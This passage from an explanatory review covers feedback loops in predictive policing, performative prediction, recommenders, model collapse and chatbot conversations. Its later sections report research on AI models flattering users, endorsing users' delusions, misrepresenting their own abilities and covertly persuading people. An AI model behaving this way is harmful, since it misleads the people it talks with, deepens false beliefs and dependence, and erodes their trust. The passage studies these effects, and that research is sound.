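| Individual | What a person is like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | World |
| Outcome | What happens to a person | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | World |
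| Sampling | Who appears in the data | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Record |
| Feature | What the system observes about a person | Viewing time depends on which videos the system offered | Record |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees the performance only of people it hired | Record |

One decision can start several loops. A police patrol may change the amount of crime by deterring it, and may also find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Pagan and colleagues point out that loops can also reduce bias.

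### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Predictive policing means using past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is one recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. Patrols are therefore proportional to recorded incidents, and only patrols produce new records.

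Let the urn start with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, and let a patrol be equally likely to find a crime in either district. The next record comes from A with probability 0.6, which raises A's share to 7/11, and from B with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. A's expected share is then

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later record, so the expected share stays at 60% for ever, although the correct figure is 50%.

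A single city gets one run of this process. In the long run, its share for A settles at a random value from the Beta(6, 4) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.6. Nine runs in ten end between 35% and 83%. In about a quarter of all runs, B ends up with more records than A, and only one run in five ends within five points of the truth. A longer history doesn't solve the problem. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, almost every run ends within five points of 60%, so the error becomes predictable but remains. If the officer chose her district by tossing a fair coin, new records would come equally from both, and the initial imbalance would fade.

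Small differences in crime make the long-run result more extreme. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records, and those records grow at their average rates, B's must multiply about 2,000-fold before B has twice as many as A. The shift is faster when the difference in crime is larger or old records are discarded sooner. In simulations based on two Oakland districts, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the urns moved towards sending every patrol to the busier district within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 56.7%.

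The remedy is to discount incidents that officers found because the system had sent them there. Ensign and colleagues keep an incident from one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If λ is the chance that a patrol finds a crime, the chances of adding a record at the start are

A: 0.6 × λ × 0.4 = 0.24λ

B: 0.4 × λ × 0.6 = 0.24λ

New records now come equally from both districts. After 90 of them, A's expected share is (6 + 45)/100, or 51%, and it keeps approaching 50%. When the districts' true crime rates differ, their shares of the records approach the ratio of those rates.

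Throwing away records wastes data. A police department could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the chance that its district was patrolled. Survey statisticians do this when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. Either method requires the department to know those chances, and every district must have some chance of a patrol, because a district that officers never visit produces no findings to reweight.

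Reports from residents also weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on reports and patrol findings, the formula in Ensign's paper gives A 46.4% of patrols, close to its correct share of 47.6%. This assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which reporting varied by district. The algorithms predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, even though the model used no patrol data.

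### Evidence from real cities

In practice, a loop like the one in the urn model would start from crime records that can already be skewed. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug-crime records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but some largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When Lum and Isaac applied an algorithm published by the company PredPol to the police records, it would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

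They then simulated the loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for targeted and untargeted places grew. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to extra discoveries, not how many officers would make. Critics also objected that PredPol's system uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study did use a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description. But a drug offence seldom has a victim who calls the police, so records of drug offences probably depend more on patrols than burglary records do.

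A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no sign that predictions of burglary and vehicle crime led to racially biased arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions, where officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

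The researchers include developers of the algorithm, but the trial's design is a more serious limitation for studying feedback loops. Because the method changed from day to day within a division, the algorithm and the analyst could both draw on records from the other's patrols. The trial compares two ways of choosing each day's targets, so it can't show how using one method for a year would change the records. It is good evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, but it provides little evidence about effects that build up over time.

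Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) comes closer to measuring one part of the loop. In November 2019, a large American city added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol's software used for choosing patrol areas. The software kept picking areas the old way as well, but officers no longer saw them. This let Jabri compare areas officers had been told to patrol with similar areas the software had picked but not passed on. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 target areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and racial disparities in arrests grew.

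These results suggest that a loop's direction depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the data, so the predicted risk falls and patrols can move elsewhere. But if patrols find traffic offences that nobody would have reported, and the system trains on them, the predicted risk rises and patrols return. The system Jabri studied did not use traffic offences for its predictions, so this second loop did not form there, though it could in a system that did use them.

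Human planning can produce the same loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive systems with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both became biased through feedback, so a city that replaced its algorithm with counts of past incidents would still have a loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. In some versions, the loop led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

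### When predictions change what they predict

The urn describes a loop in which predictions affect only the recorded data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general theory that also covers predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which it calls performative. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In this theory, the distribution depends on the deployed model and is written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training.

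Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts case Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In symbols, a stable model θₛ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θₛ). Stability compares all models on the same data, whereas optimality compares each model on the data it would produce.

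Developers commonly respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The condition requires the data to respond weakly to the model relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. If ε exceeds this limit, retraining may never settle.

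Suppose a bank predicts θ, the percentage of its borrowers who will default. It raises interest rates when θ is high, and the higher rates cause more defaults, so the actual percentage averages 10 + 0.5θ. The bank starts with θ = 0 and after each round sets θ to the average it just observed.

| Prediction in use | Average outcome that follows | Error on the data used to fit it | Error once in use |
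|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none fitted | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 20 (limit) | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each model fits the data it was trained on, but using it changes the outcome. The distance to 20 halves with every round. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.5. If each predicted point caused 1.2 extra points of default, the sequence would begin 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and would not settle.

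The bank's forecast of 20 is correct on average, and retraining no longer changes it. Yet twice as many borrowers default as when the bank predicted zero and charged no extra interest. The model is stable and, if the spread of outcomes around the average stays the same, optimal. Both terms describe only how well the bank predicts, not how its forecasts affect borrowers.

Stable and optimal models can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of the likelier side, which then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the likelier side comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident but has a lower average loss, because its forecasts make the coin more predictable. A company that optimises performative risk can therefore gain by making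 its customers more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that the two can be far apart in general, and offers methods for finding the optimum directly. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is a strong assumption because people may respond differently to a forecast after a year of seeing it.

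### Recommender systems

Online shops and video services choose what to show people based on their past clicks, which depended on earlier recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They tested four common types of recommender, as well as random recommendations and ideal ones based on each user's true tastes.

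In one version, the researchers trained each system once, after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items. In the other, they retrained it every round after the first ten. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. With repeated training, every system except the random one made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, without a matching gain in the value users got from them. Users who got less value tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to their neighbours'.

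Users' tastes never changed in the simulation, so the loop worked entirely through behaviour and records. The systems treated what people chose from a list as what they would have chosen without recommendations. The comparison between single and repeated training is imperfect because the retrained systems also started with less data from before any recommendations. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could make users better off and less alike, much as discounting patrol findings corrects the urn. The simulation does not account for the possibility that real users might resist bad recommendations or come to like what they see.

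### Language models trained on earlier models' text

Language models learn from web pages, and people now publish many pages that such models wrote or edited. *Model collapse* is a decline in quality or variety when developers train successive models on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of equal size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Successive models trained without the original text got steadily worse at predicting real articles. The decline was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

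Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages, and a model generates 1,000 passages to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those passages would not learn the fact and could not pass it on. The same happens in the urn model, where a district with no records gets no patrols and so no new records.

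The threat to real models depends largely on whether developers keep the old data, which Shumailov's harsher experiment replaced in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when training mixes real and synthetic data.

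Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of them conflicting, and argues that popular predictions of catastrophe misread the evidence. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model that improves from 80% to 85% has collapsed if natural data would have taken it to 90%. It has not collapsed if the term means progressive decline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single sequence of models instead of the average over many, because developers train only one. The difference matters in the urn example, where the average stays the same but individual runs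 end far apart.

It looks unlikely that any developer that keeps its older data will face the most dramatic scenario, in which models train only on their predecessors' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* notes that synthetic text has enabled significant improvements in language models. A gradual narrowing is more plausible. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that about four-fifths of the increase in AI-written or AI-edited pages comes from poorly connected websites, while the most central sites contain the least. Developers who favour well-connected sites will therefore collect less of this text. Even so, earlier models increasingly influence the style and conventions that newer ones learn.

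### The lock-in hypothesis

A model can influence the next model through people, even when they write every word themselves. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people. This loop could make a population confident in something false.

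Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes independent observations and also consults the AI, which bases its answer on what users believe. The users take that answer as fresh evidence, although it partly contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI, the group fails to converge on the truth when

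(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

Having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet only if the AI gives each user a fixed weight however many there are. If it averages their views instead, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the left side reduces to λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI acquires independently of people work against lock-in.

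They also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views on four controversial topics, and on each topic opinion converged near one extreme. This is not very surprising, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches. But over the whole period, variety on these topics rose among users of GPT-3.5 and fell among users of GPT-4. When the researchers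 followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

Even a clear drop would not prove that beliefs had passed from the model to its users and back. A new version may attract different users or be better at different tasks, which changes what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and call for randomised experiments. The hypothesised mechanism is possible, and the data so far are compatible with it but give it little support.

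### Why a held-out test set looks fine

Developers usually check a model on a *held-out test set*, data they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether a feedback loop has distorted the data, because the test examples come from the same loop.

Suppose 80% of the records in one run of the urn are from district A. If the city sets aside a random tenth of the records for testing, about 80% of those will also be from A, and a model that predicts 80% will score very well even though crime is equal. A larger test set would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. At the hospital, the held-out prescriptions include wrong doses that are labelled correct because the pharmacist approved them, so a model that repeats her errors will score higher than one that catches them.

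Such a test can also rank the wrong system first. Chaney and colleagues warn that data gathered while one recommender is in use favour similar recommenders. Their example is MovieLens, a film website whose public datasets many researchers use to compare systems. The site recommends films by finding patterns in many users' ratings, so systems that work the same way will probably do better on its data.

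Testing on data collected after deployment helps in some cases. It would expose the bank's early models, since the one that predicts a 10% default rate would face 15%, but not the final model, which predicts 20% and gets 20%. New data from existing users may also mislead a developer about everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

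High accuracy on held-out data is therefore poor evidence that a developer has controlled feedback loops, as the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems that keep learning. Better evidence has to come from data the system did not influence. Lum and Isaac used a health survey that did not depend on where police patrolled, and Shumailov and colleagues could detect their models' decline because they tested every generation on the original human-written articles. Where no such data exist, a developer can create some by keeping the system from influencing a random share of cases. The hospital could have a second pharmacist check a random sample of prescriptions without seeing the system's flags or the first pharmacist's decisions.

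## Feedback loops through people: when conversation changes the user

A feedback loop can also form inside a single conversation, with no retraining. Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that a colleague left her off an email and that it felt deliberate. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts and that her reaction makes sense. In her next message, she says the colleague is "undermining" her, and the chatbot helps her list earlier incidents that fit. By the tenth message she wants to file a formal complaint, and the chatbot drafts a good one.

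Each reply is a reasonable answer to the message before it, but the replies also influence what the user writes next. She suspects something in her first message and treats it as fact by her tenth. A reviewer who reads only the last exchange would miss this change, because that exchange shows only a competent letter for someone who says a colleague has mistreated her. A static evaluation would miss it for the same reason.

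*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) breaks down how a conversation changes the user into steps. The user interprets a reply through her existing beliefs and mood. How much weight she gives it depends partly on how fluent and authoritative it sounds. She then works it into her own reasoning, which shapes what she writes next and how readily she defers to the system. The paper is conceptual and has no new data, but it gives examples of technically correct replies that could do harm. For instance, a confident answer to an ambiguous management question may stop a manager from asking anyone else.

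There is good evidence that back-and-forth conversation makes AI systems more persuasive. In experiments on British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

### When the loop grows and when it fades

A simple model shows how harmless-looking replies could add up. Let x be the distance between the nurse's view and the view her evidence supports. The chatbot's reply reflects g times that distance, and she moves a fraction w of the way towards the reply. Friends, events and other sources then remove a fraction c of the original distance. After one exchange the distance is

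x × [1 + w(g − 1) − c]

so it grows only if w(g − 1) is greater than c. Suppose the chatbot exaggerates her view by a fifth (g = 1.2) and she moves a tenth of the way towards each reply (w = 0.1). Each reply then adds 2% to the distance, which no reviewer would notice.

| Outside correction per exchange (c) | Distance after 100 exchanges |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 times the original |
| 1% | 2.7 times the original |
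| 3% | 0.37 times the original |

The numbers are invented, and real views can't keep moving at a constant rate. But the model shows why the same chatbot could harm someone who talks to nobody else but not someone who discusses her day with colleagues. If the chatbot instead states what the evidence supports, whatever the user believes, g is 0 and each exchange removes a tenth of the distance, even without outside help.

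### Learning a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people absorb a machine's bias. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

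The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. The faces didn't help predict these random answers, so the most accurate strategy was to always choose the more common one, which was right 53% of the time.

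Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "more sad" responses among their first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3% while they worked with the network. This is a large effect (d = 0.84, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The share also grew with exposure, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

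When people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, their bias did not grow significantly. Another group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and reached 55.3% in the last block. Both the biased answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the growth in bias.

This is strong evidence that people can learn a bias from a machine and carry it into their own judgements. But the experiment didn't test a full feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers and it did not adapt to individual users. People who learn from a fixed network may drift towards its 65% but have no reason to go beyond it, whereas a chatbot that adapts to each user has no such fixed point.

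People also resist a bias that is large and easy to see. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the answer by about 25 points, but using it raised people's own estimates by only 2 points (d = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm over more trials, and their bias reached 5 points (d = 0.72). An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32).

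Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a system has changed their judgement.

A third experiment by Glickman and Sharot used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men, well above their real share of the profession. Among 100 participants, those who saw such pictures became more inclined to choose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

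### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. It can be hard to spot in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check the reply against. A chatbot can be sycophantic while contradicting the user, for example by assuring someone who thinks he behaved badly that he did the right thing.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI affirms users' actions. Across 11 models, it did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

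Those authors may have had a better case than Reddit readers thought. Another test avoids relying on readers' judgment by giving models both sides of the same moral conflict. *When the market asks no price*, a theoretical paper on chatbot use, reports that models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Each answer might look fair by itself, but together they show that the verdict often depends on who is asking.

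Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between people who got sycophantic replies and those who got disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

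| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment, but a drop of half a point after one short conversation still matters. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who got disapproving AI replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones. The researchers did not check whether anyone in the live experiment went on to apologise.

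Participants trusted the same advice less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

The experiments have no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from agreement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. There is some reason to think disapproval accounts for much of the difference. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Its arguments against people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but its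 arguments in support had no detectable effect.

People may already have heard most of the arguments for their own politics, whereas someone who has just quarrelled with his sister may be unsure who was right and want to be told. Even if agreement adds nothing to what he already believes, it can do harm by replacing advice that would have changed his mind. In the experiments, sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

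Participants' greater willingness to return could turn a single bad answer into a loop. People who prefer an agreeable adviser will consult it more often and rate it more highly, and developers may use those ratings in training. But agreement isn't always a fault. A chatbot trained to challenge every user would fail a woman who blames herself for her partner's violence and needs to hear that she is not responsible.

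### Reinforced delusions

In the most alarming reports, people come to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they have made a world-changing discovery or that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen them. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "technological *folie à deux*", after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. In their account, the user proposes an idea, the chatbot endorses and elaborates it, and the user returns with a stronger version.

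Much of the evidence consists of case reports, news stories and lawsuits. These can establish that a chatbot endorsed a delusion in a particular conversation, and a transcript may show the belief growing. But they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, or how often such cases occur. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year. Then 20,000 of 100 million adult chatbot users would fall ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their beliefs.

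*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how such delusions might develop, cites a study of chat logs by Moore and colleagues. They found that users tended to keep talking when a chatbot endorsed their delusions, ascribed grand significance to them or misrepresented its own abilities. Endorsement may keep people engaged, but the same pattern would appear if the most deluded users write the most and draw out the most agreement.

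Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers, so the closest controlled evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model could substantially change average belief in either direction, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory.

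Three of the findings are reassuring. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, an instruction to give only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But the model in the experiment was instructed to persuade, whereas in the reported delusions it mostly followed the user's lead. Participants also started out unsure of the theory. A delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence, so a correction that works on a doubtful volunteer may not work on a patient. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move people towards false beliefs, but it does not show that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

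### Emotional dependence

People can become dependent on a chatbot without believing anything false. A lonely man talks to one in the evening and feels better, so the next evening he talks to it again instead of phoning a friend. After a year he may have fewer friends. Yet each kind reply helped him, and a reviewer would rightly rate it as supportive.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the main experiment on how chatbot conversations change users, a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily. Personal conversations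 slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, though they tended to reduce dependence. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

People usually cite that last result, but it does not come from random assignment. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. People who are already distressed may use chatbots more. Suppose lonely people start at 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, use a chatbot for an hour a day and fall to 55. Less lonely people start at 30, use it for five minutes a day and fall to 29. The heavy users end up 26 points lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot helped them more.

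Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes only part of this problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week will become lonelier and may also start to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely on average.

In a related study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and very heavy use was associated with more self-reported dependence. An average over all users would hardly reflect what happens to this group. Like the trial, logs can't show whether heavy use made people dependent or the reverse.

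### Observable signs

Overreliance on an AI for comfort is harder to identify than overreliance on it for factual advice, because comfort can't be wrong in the same way and no number of hours is obviously too many. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Its taxonomy, published in November 2026, lists 14 signs that an observer can find in a user's messages. It lists 35 kinds of harm separately, so researchers can test whether the signs and the harms occur together.

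They applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The table shows ten of the signs.

| Sign in the user's messages | Histories with the sign (of 114) | Total instances |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a companion with experiences of its own | 58 | 457 |
| Shares details of private life | 35 | 608 |
| Treats its personal advice as trustworthy | 22 | 201 |
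| Turns to it for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Lets it settle emotional questions, such as whether a reaction is justified | 13 | 87 |
| Takes on a mood from it | 9 | 32 |
| Gets upset when it fails to play its role | 8 | 42 |
| Claims that it alone can meet a need | 5 | 16 |
| Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 |

At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but this doesn't mean that most users relied on the AI too much. The two most common signs come close to describing what companion apps are for, and asking an AI character about its life as a spy counted as the first of them. The signs lower in the table are more worrying and much rarer. Five of the 114 histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any sign, which fits the concentration that Phang and colleagues found.

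Harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5% of the histories, mostly as negative emotions or dependency. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single sign reliably went with harm, and that the way the signs combined with distress, loss of autonomy or a lack of other support mattered more. They recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns and take stronger measures as a pattern gets worse. Language models detected 12 of the 14 signs reasonably well in a test sample, so companies could look for such patterns automatically.

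Some signs of dependence barely show up in transcripts. Compulsive return shows more in when and how often someone opens an app than in what he writes there, and a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it. Half of the histories with usable dates covered less than a few hours, too short to show dependence growing. Users' reactions when a service ends can reveal more. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

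These reactions show that people had become attached, but attachment alone is not evidence of harm. People also grieve for friends who were good for them. Some users credit companion chatbots with relieving their loneliness or easing suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning, when a friend or therapist may not be. In recent American surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues, 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A rule that cut off every user who showed signs of attachment would take away something many of them value, and might do the most harm to those with the least other support.

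*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, distinguishes risks that researchers have observed from risks they infer from companies' incentives. Researchers have observed unsafe replies to distressed users and emotional reliance among some heavy users. The idea that companies design companions to hold people's attention at the expense of their welfare is plausible, but the review treats it as a hypothesis to test.

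### Do small effects accumulate?

Many of these worries depend on small effects adding up over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this most directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

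Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by eight weeks of use would therefore have greatly overestimated the cumulative effect.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The small effect may therefore reflect few arguments, weak arguments or people's resistance to them. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting covert political influence in real life, because real users wouldn't raise the topic more often either. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force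 people into a persuasive conversation.

But users seek agreement and company on their own. The nurse may bring up her quarrel every day, and the lonely man opens the app because he wants to talk. Both get far more exposure than the trial's participants did. The trial also used a chatbot that opposed people's views, whereas a sycophantic one supports them. The result is good evidence against assuming that small effects always accumulate, but weak evidence about sycophancy or dependence.

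Whether repeated conversations add up depends on how fast each effect fades. In one of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. If every conversation has the same initial effect s, and a fraction r of it survives until the next one, the total approaches

s / (1 − r)

With one conversation a month and r at 40%, the total never exceeds 1.7 times the effect of the first conversation. With one a week and the same rate of fading, the limit is about five times. This assumes the effect keeps fading at a constant rate. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total has no limit, and researchers can't tell the two possibilities apart from a single follow-up after a month.

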